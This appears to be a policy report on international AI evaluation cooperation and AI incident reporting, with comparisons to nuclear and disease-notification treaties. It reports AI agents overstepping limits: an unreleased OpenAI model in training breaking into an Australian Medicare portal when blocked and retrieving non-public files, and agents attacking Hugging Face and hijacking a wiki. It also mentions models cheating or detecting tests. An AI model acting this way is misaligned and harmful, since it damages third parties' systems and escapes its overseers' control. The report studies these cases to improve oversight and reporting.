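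On the easier set, the models solved about half of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so their scores depend on how an institute counts successes. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, an institute that reports the average will give it 30 percent. An institute that counts any success in ten attempts will give it 97 percent (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). Both institutes would be reporting honestly, but a minister who saw only one of the results could draw the wrong conclusion.

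### Who ran the tests

Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published role of every institute in the three exercises. It distinguishes authority over design, such as choosing tasks and scoring rules, from control of the computers, funds and model access that a test needs. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results.

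Kenya's role grew between the language and agent exercises. Its staff reviewed Kiswahili replies in the first and wrote ten fraud tasks for the second, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. They found none for Canada either, so national wealth cannot be the only reason. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

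A member that only reviews replies has to trust the institute that produced them. It can point out that an AI judge misreads Kiswahili, but it cannot change the judge and repeat the test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make members more equal and let more of them confirm one another's results.

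The United States took no part in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since then.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
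- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them
- state how uncertain the results are and make test conditions realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

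Several of these points address problems that arose in the joint tests. The choice between best and ordinary performance, for example, explains much of the gap in the pilot's reading scores. But none of the eight points sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so two governments could follow all of them, get the same result and still disagree about whether to act.

The open question of what information evaluators should share bears most directly on trust between states. Other open questions include whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how strict report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

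Members returned to these questions in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian paper that argues for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive test material on hacking or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and details of successful jailbreaks. A French paper advises institutes with few resources to ask first which decision a test could change.

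The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is mainly for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software grade the answers. Its advice includes keeping full logs and watching for models that cheat or detect that they are being tested. It also recommends setting aside some questions for the final score, typically 20 to 30 percent, and not looking at them while adjusting the instructions to the model. Otherwise, the score may only measure how well the instructions fit those questions.

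The guidance does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. Governments worried about weapons or runaway agents need help with these subjects, but the science is less settled there and detailed advice would be riskier to publish. Members plan to work on agent testing next.

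### Deciding what to share

Thurnherr proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what information to share. An institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust or agreement, or improve other institutes' abilities. If so, it checks that the information contains no company secrets and that a leak could not help someone misuse a model or build a more capable one.

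If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the Network but may still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

| Information | Company secrets? | Harm if leaked? | Thurnherr's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards | No | No | Share by default |
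| Detailed test methods | Sometimes | Depends on the subject | Case by case |
| Pre-release results, shared after release | Possibly | Possibly | Case by case |
| Pre-release results, shared before release | Yes | Possibly | High trust only |

Evaluation standards cover matters such as which models to test and how to report the results. They reveal little about any company and would not help a criminal. The same is true of rules for managing risk, definitions of an AI incident and general testing software.

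Deciding who should see detailed methods is harder because the danger depends on the subject. An institute can safely publish its method for testing arithmetic, but a method for testing knowledge of pathogens could show an attacker how to get around a model's refusals. For the pathogen test, the institute might give the Network its scoring rules and a few harmless examples, and share the full set of examples only with a partner that can protect it.

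Competitors would learn what a company is about to sell if they saw test results from its unreleased model. Foreign governments would learn how far the company has come, which makes an AI race more dangerous in some models of such races. Once the model is on sale, competitors can measure much of this themselves, so Thurnherr moves the results to the middle tier. By then, other governments can no longer use them to prepare before the release.

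The tier for trusted partners also contains model weights, access to unreleased models and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies.

Thurnherr's restrictions on company secrets come from the institutes' dependence on developers. An institute with only voluntary access needs the developer's consent for each new model. If it passes on a trade secret, the developer can refuse access to later models or hand over less information. The institute may not notice what is missing, since it often doesn't know what to ask for.

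This risk grows with the number of partners told. If, for illustration, each partner independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a result, telling all nine other members carries about a 17 percent risk of at least one leak (1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup>). An institute might therefore trust every member and still prefer to tell only one.

A legal right to information would weaken the developer's threat to withdraw, but a leaked weapons test would be just as dangerous. Thurnherr expects her categories to change if institutes gain such powers. She also warns that institutes that share too much of their research may all come to rely on the same methods. They would then repeat the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that a result was right.

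### Access in Britain and the United States

British and American testers get early access to AI models mainly through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. These memoranda do not give the British institute a legal right to inspect a model.

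The US and UK governments agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. That November they published results from parallel pre-release tests for the first time, after both countries' institutes had examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", so they divided the work more than they checked each other's findings. They tested OpenAI's o1 together in the following weeks. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a limited period of access before the model's release that December.

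These tests went further than any Network exercise. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download, and the report on the agent exercise does not mention an unreleased model. A Japanese or Kenyan official could read what the UK and US published about o1, but could not repeat the tests before the model went on sale.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US order that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 showed that a foreign tester needs more than a developer's consent for access. In the wording the company quoted, the order covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, with no exception for allied governments. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

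The US government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its top models, but gave no specific details of its concern, according to a company statement reported in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

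The US government reversed the freeze in stages. On June 26 it cleared Mythos 5 for selected American organizations, including government departments. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and foreign users regained access to that model on July 1. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* attributes the order to fears that foreign adversaries would use the models for cyberattacks, and reports that investors had warned that a freeze would give Chinese competitors an advantage.

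Foreign governments regained less access than American ones. From July 1 they could use Fable 5 as customers, with the safeguards Anthropic applied to the product. Anthropic planned to work with US officials to give more domestic and overseas partners access to Mythos 5, the more restricted model, through Glasswing, its program for vetted organizations that search for security flaws. A foreign institute that wanted to test Mythos 5 this way would need both Anthropic and the US government to agree.

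The British institute may have been better placed than most to keep its access in June. In July, it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans and compared it with leading American models. But the scores for the American models could come from tests run before the suspension, so they do not prove that British testers kept their access.

The order is weak evidence that Washington distrusts its allies, since officials who feared only hostile states might still have issued a hasty rule that covered all foreigners. It still had a serious effect on allies, because an institute cannot plan a program of tests around a model that may become unavailable without warning. The order also came without an explanation, so allied institutes could not check whether American officials had found a new danger in the models, which they would have needed to know about.

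### Better methods, limited trust

The Network has improved testing methods, but there is much less evidence that it has made its members trust one another more. Kydd's account of costly signals helps explain why. Governments lose almost nothing by sharing the information that passes both of Thurnherr's tests, so a government that planned to conceal its most dangerous results could share its reporting standards as readily as an honest one. Most members also trusted each other before the Network existed, and the state the United States trusts least on AI is not a member.

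Thurnherr is more hopeful, arguing that openness by the British and American institutes would show others that they take their responsibility seriously and make deeper cooperation possible later. The pilot gives her some support, since Singapore let two other governments find faults in its software and published both the old score and the corrected one. Institutes that have done this once may find it easier to report a more serious mistake. But the American absence from the agent exercise and the lack of any later joint exercise suggest that such openness is not yet well established.

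Shared methods are useful even without more trust. If Britain reports that a released model can break into a computer network and publishes its settings and scoring rules, Japan can repeat the test instead of taking Britain's word. If the model is unreleased, Japan still has to rely on Britain or the United States, whose institutes in turn rely on the developer. A joint test of an unreleased model by several members, with shared logs, would be a stronger sign of trust because a leak would hurt both the developer and the government that arranged the access. The British and American institutes took that risk when they jointly tested o1 in 2024, but the Network has not published a test of this kind.

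## How news of an AI incident reaches a foreign government

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until September, from other Australian officials. They had learned of it from an email that OpenAI sent to an address for tip-offs from the public.

### The Medicare case

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. During internal training, OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company never intended to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. When the portal blocked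 access to some of the information, the model broke in.

The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct most of the following sequence, which is given in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files | Detection: neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices |
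| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the break-in while reviewing old training runs | Disclosure: the company does not tell Australia |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the public tip-off address | Delivery: nobody at the agency notices the email until the next afternoon |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the country's cyber-intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | Escalation: staff rate the impact as "low" |
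| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | Coordination: the agency had not yet contacted the institute |
| October 6 | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | Enforcement: Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such incidents |

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the break-in 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had a record of it. For at least another 29 days, the company had the record but had not told Australia. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government.

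OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company waited 29 days because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said the email went to that address because staff saw a technical problem and looked for technical counterparts.

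OpenAI had better contacts. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) summarizes a September 5 statement in which the company said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide on such cases. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. That meeting did not produce a formal notice either.

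The Australian side also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. On September 18, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. The next day a minister's adviser suggested telling the AI Safety Institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), and a briefing for the minister repeated this. That may have been wrong, because the company's public statement of September 28, as IT-Online reports it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also reports Marles's assurance that visits by OpenAI's agents to three other government sites were "entirely normal" and involved only public information.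 But days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's system, and that it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

The published timeline does not show the US government passing a warning to Australia. In mid-September, OpenAI was still working on a way to report such incidents to Washington, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

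### How a developer finds its own agents

A developer can take days to recognize that its own agents carried out an attack, even after the victim has noticed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI discovered on July 20, according to its technical report, that its own agents were the likely source. During the four days after the disclosure, OpenAI could not have told a government who was behind the attack.

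OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it searched its old records in response to the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. OpenAI says the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialized processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could repeat it even if they had the logs. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, a finding Australia also has to take on trust.

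Monitoring during training is cheaper and much faster. Kwon said an alarm now goes off when a model in training misuses the internet, and that this had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. If the same alarm had worked in June, it would have saved more time than any legal deadline, because the deadlines in current laws start only when the developer knows about an incident.

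### What the reporting laws require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

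The EU AI Act leaves the exact deadlines to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. A first report is due within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms the Act covers. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be incomplete, because the developer sends updates while the problem continues and a final report once it is over.

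California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

- tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
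- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles the Californian law, but has a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Recipient | May the recipient tell another state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's role | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if that state has a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
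| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services | The act names state bodies and the federal government, but no foreign ones |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The act creates no channel to foreign governments |

Federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary, and the White House's call for developers to report carries no known sanctions. Federal officials could pass a Californian report to an ally such as Australia through existing security channels, though California cannot make them do so.

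None of these laws requires anyone to warn the foreign government whose network an agent has entered. The Wuzhen report's findings suggest this gap is common.

### The deadlines applied to the Medicare dates

The table shows when each deadline would have expired if OpenAI first learned of the break-in on August 12, the date by which it had a record of it. It also shows how long before the September 10 email each deadline would have expired.

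| Rule | Deadline | Days before the email | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | August 15 | 26 | No. The act was not yet in force, and the harm was probably too small |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 | 24 | Probably not. The model was unreleased, and the break-in was in Australia and did little damage |
| California, 15 days | August 27 | 14 | Probably not. There was no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no published evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI |

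The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but in the Medicare case an unreleased model reached a real government system. Legislators expected models to become dangerous to outsiders mainly after release. Agents that use the internet during training greatly weaken this assumption.

Even if all three laws had applied, they would have shortened only the 29 days that OpenAI had the record. New York's deadline would have reduced the total delay from 92 days to 66, and California's to 78, assuming someone forwarded the report to the Australian government the same day and the government still took nine days to pass it on internally.

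OpenAI has since set itself deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, which covers cases in which a model behaves in unintended ways. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Counted from August 12, those deadlines would have fallen on August 20 and 28. But complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed deadline, and the Medicare breach could easily have been one of them. The framework also mainly governs publication, while the affected government needs to be told sooner and in more detail than the public.

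### Why a developer might still say nothing

A reporting deadline matters only if a developer expects to lose more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a hidden incident will be discovered, its expected penalty is at most $50,000, less than a tenth of what OpenAI says it spends on its search each day. The lawsuits and bad publicity that may follow a report could easily cost more. An EU fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the same 5 percent chance of discovery, a company with $20 billion in sales would face an expected penalty of up to $30 million.

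The Australian government is trying to change both sides of this calculation. On November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents' cyber incidents and misaligned behavior. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new regulator will accompany the requirement. Head Topics reports that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, and that officials are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system.

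The protection would make reporting easier, but a new criminal offence could make it riskier. If a report can lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers will want to investigate before the company sends one, which is roughly what OpenAI did in August. The government could avoid this by promising not to use a timely first notice as evidence against the sender, but it has not yet settled such details. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date.

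### Information that a regulator demands

A regulator can request information instead of waiting for reports. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and issued binding requests for information that month. Under the AI Act, such a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses, or gives a false or incomplete answer, risks a fine.

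Requests for information could shorten the time a developer stays silent about an incident it knows about. For example, the Commission could ask a developer to list every case in the past year in which its AI agents entered a computer system without permission. The developer could no longer wait until it judged a case ready to disclose, and it would take a risk by leaving one out. But a regulator needs some idea of what to ask, and a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Australia would not automatically see the answers either, because the Act's confidentiality rules also cover information a company provides on request.

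### A common form for incident reports

Governments that do pass on reports will find it hard to compare them if each government uses its own definitions. The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, only a few of them mandatory, cover matters such as what happened and when, which AI system was involved, how serious the harm was and who suffered it. A country can use the framework within its own laws, but it does not oblige anyone to complete a report or send one abroad.

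The OECD distinguishes an incident, which has led to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. The Medicare breach is hard to classify. The agent got into private files, but OpenAI and the Australian government found no evidence that it saw patients' records, and Services Australia took the portal offline itself as a precaution. One government might record the breach as an incident and another as a hazard. With a shared form, both could describe the same facts in the same fields, and an agency receiving the form could see which facts were missing, which is harder with an unstructured email from an engineer to a tip-off address.

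The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify incidents in news reports from around the world. The monitor is useful for spotting trends and does not depend on governments' cooperation. But it generally cannot find an event before journalists do, so it could hardly have shown the Medicare case before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on September 24, two weeks after the email. It is also biased toward events that get press coverage and will not include an incident that a company and a government agree to keep quiet.

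The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they manage risks and handle incidents. Twenty organizations took part in the first round.

A foreign official can learn from these answers whether a company claims to have an incident procedure, and can compare its claims with those of other companies. This might help before an incident, because the official can ask whom the company will contact. Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach this way, since the questionnaire covers general practices and not individual events. The OECD does not audit the answers, so a careless company can describe an excellent procedure. By the reasoning in Kydd's model, taking part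 is therefore weak evidence of whether a company will report an embarrassing failure.

### Near misses and the companies' own channel

Companies share some information about dangers with one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on flaws in models, threats such as attempted theft, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only to improve safety and security.

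Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that governments should keep formal incident reports separate from voluntary information sharing. A company sends an incident report to an authority after an event that meets a legal definition. Voluntary sharing goes in several directions and also covers near misses, odd behavior and early warnings. If describing a near miss to others triggers a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will tell it to say less.

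The Forum also warns that a broad duty to report would produce too many reports. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a month, ten of them serious, and has time to read 100. If it picks them at random, it will read about one serious report. With a narrower definition of a reportable incident, it might receive only 50, five of them serious, and read them all. It would deal with a larger number of serious cases, but the other five would never reach it.

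Under a voluntary system for reporting near misses, a company alone can decide which cases to disclose, and a foreign government has no chance to disagree. OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, and Fortune (2026) writes that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the case because it considered it not to be a security incident and similar to behavior it had already reported. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said of the Hugging Face attack that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what was happening, and called for tougher oversight.

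Later events have also weakened the Forum's advice on deadlines. It recommends reporting timelines that allow for "thorough analysis", because early reports may be unreliable. That worry is reasonable, since the statement about credentials in OpenAI's email was apparently wrong. But Services Australia took the portal offline within hours of confirming the flaw, and it could have done so in August with the same incomplete information. Five months after the Forum published its advice, Kwon, whose company is a member, told the Australian parliament that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

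The case for a protected channel for reporting AI near misses is stronger than the case for leaving reporting to the companies. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names and publishes the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could let governments learn about near misses without turning every report into a legal case. The Forum's exchange is currently limited to its member companies, though it says it is exploring sharing with governments. It also says the exchange's first year led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief describes none of them.

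### Sharing centers and plans registered in advance

One proposal is a permanent center that collects incident reports and passes on what others need to know. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from companies, government and civil society which steps would do most for AI security. They ranked dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Two security companies whose employees worked on the paper could profit from some of its recommendations, but RAND, a research organization that also took part, had independent reviewers check for this.

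Other industries already have such centers, and the US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025. Its staff would know which agency in a victim's country to call, and could remove trade secrets before passing on a warning. But a national center serves its own country's interests first. The experts in Gekker and colleagues give top priority to deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and a center built for that purpose will be cautious about telling other countries how an American agent got into a network. Allies might receive warnings quickly, but a rival would probably need a separate agreement, such as the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September.

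A center also needs someone to act on its warnings. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers and governments have put most of their effort into preventing failures and very little into agreeing on what to do after one. His proposed remedy, which borrows from nuclear safety and disease control, is a registry of response plans. It would work as follows:

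1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as an agent copying itself out of a company's network.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps, such as two organizations that each expect the other to make the first call.
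4. Drills and real incidents show which plans failed, and the panel revises the scenarios.

Organizations may also fail to carry out their plans. Mengesha therefore suggests that they post a bond, which they lose if they do not act when the conditions they set are met. Mengesha also suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as access to public computing power. In Quek's terms, the bond ties the organizations' hands. It works only if the authority can tell that the conditions were met, so a developer could keep its bond by hiding an incident.

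Companies have reasons to resist. A detailed plan takes away their freedom to decide in a crisis, and a badly placed threshold can cause false alarms or miss a real danger. Preparation also benefits everyone, but the burden falls on those who prepare, so each company has a reason to leave it to others. Mengesha answers that a registry is worth having if participants coordinate better than they would without it, even if it doesn't guarantee cooperation.

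For the Medicare case, a useful plan could have been short. OpenAI would have promised to call the national cyber agency of any country whose government systems its agents had entered, within a day of finding out and before finishing its investigation. The Australian plan would have named a duty officer to take the call and listed who to inform that day, including the AI Safety Institute. But Mengesha's registry belongs to a single public authority, so the two governments would also have had to exchange these parts of their plans. They could have done this without revealing trade secrets or a model's capabilities, because the plans need little more than names, telephone numbers and deadlines.

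## What nuclear-accident and disease treaties show about reporting bad news

Governments had to decide whether to admit nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks long before they faced the same choice over AI. A nuclear convention written after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) now oblige them to report such events. Neither agreement sets a penalty for staying silent, so the decision still depends largely on what a government expects to gain or lose by reporting.

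### When it pays to report

Suppose a government discovers an accident that nobody abroad knows about. Reporting it has a cost, *C*, such as lost trade and tourism, and brings some help, *B*, such as medicine or foreign experts. If the government hides the accident, there is a chance *k* that others find out, and it then suffers a loss of *D*. This loss includes the restrictions it tried to avoid and an extra penalty for concealment, such as a reputation for lying. Reporting is worth *B* − *C* and hiding is worth −*kD* on average, so the government does better by reporting if:

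*B* + *kD* > *C*

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Let *C* be 10, *B* be 2 and *D* be 12. If *k* is 0.4, the left side is 2 + 4.8 = 6.8, and the government hides the accident. If *k* is 0.8, the left side is 11.6, and the government reports it. The government switches from hiding to reporting when *k* passes two thirds.

Better detection makes hiding riskier, but other governments can also reduce the harm from reporting by imposing milder restrictions. If the restrictions were worth 4 points instead of 10, *C* would fall to 4 and *D* to 6. The government would then report whenever *k* was above one third.

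The duty to report covers only accidents that a government knows about. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) observe that the threat of trade and travel sanctions discourages countries from looking for outbreaks as well as from reporting them. A health ministry that runs few tests can truthfully say that it found no outbreak.

### How Swedish instruments exposed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, April 26, 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning, radiation monitors at the gates of Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometers away, sounded an alarm as employees were leaving. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection heard about the alarm at around 10 a.m., according to its *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986).

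Forsmark's managers could not find the source and, according to Kyiv Post, sent about 800 people away from the plant. Similar readings then came in from elsewhere in Sweden and Finland, and weather data showed the wind had carried the material from the east. Air-sampling stations run by Sweden's defense research institute helped map the fallout early on, according to an IAEA article. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb. Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026) recounts that a Polish station also detected the cloud that day.

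Time reported that Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the Chernobyl explosion, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement admitting an accident.

For an accident of this size, *k* was close to 1, but Soviet officials had some reason to think they could keep it secret. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste had exploded at the Mayak complex in the Urals. The fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

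### The convention of 1986

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and inspects nuclear material. The Soviet Union signed on the first day, and the convention took effect on October 27.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. This applies to private operators as well as government facilities. The state must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", giving the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the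 cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and add to this as the emergency develops. Each member names a contact point that is staffed around the clock.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report an accident "forthwith" if the release could matter to another state, but it sets no limit in hours. The state where the accident happened first decides whether it meets that threshold, and the convention gives nobody a right to enter the site and check. Members that disagree can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. For accidents below the threshold and those involving nuclear weapons, the convention says only that states "may" report them. The Mayak explosion of 1957 would probably not have required a report, because its fallout did not cross a border.

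One article of the convention lets a member with no nuclear industry ask the IAEA to study how to set up radiation monitors if it borders a non-member that has nuclear plants. In the rule, this raises *k* even though the neighbor has no duty to report.

Few accidents since 1986 have sent dangerous amounts of radiation across a border, so the convention has had few tests. The largest came in March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Television showed the damage to the world, so Japan could not have hidden the accident, but it was harder for other countries to find out how bad it was. The IAEA's 2015 report describes early communication with Japan's contact point as difficult. Japanese regulators first rated the accident 4 on the seven-level international scale, and raised it to 7, the same level as Chernobyl,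 a month later. That April the plant's owner released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had warned it first.

In 2017, the detection of a radioactive release did not lead any government to admit to it. That autumn, stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Wind calculations pointed to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so even an honest government could have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not apply.

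### What the health regulations require

By the 1980s, the WHO's older regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Many governments still didn't report outbreaks because they wanted to protect trade and travel. SARS, a new and often deadly lung disease that appeared in southern China in November 2002, was not on the list. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes the Chinese government's early fear that disclosure would hurt its economy. The WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in June 2007.

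It replaced the short list of diseases with a test in an annex to the regulations. A government asks four questions about an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

According to the WHO's *Reporting events*, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if it answers "yes" to two questions in the test for reporting an event. Governments must always report smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza. The test also covers chemical and radiological events.

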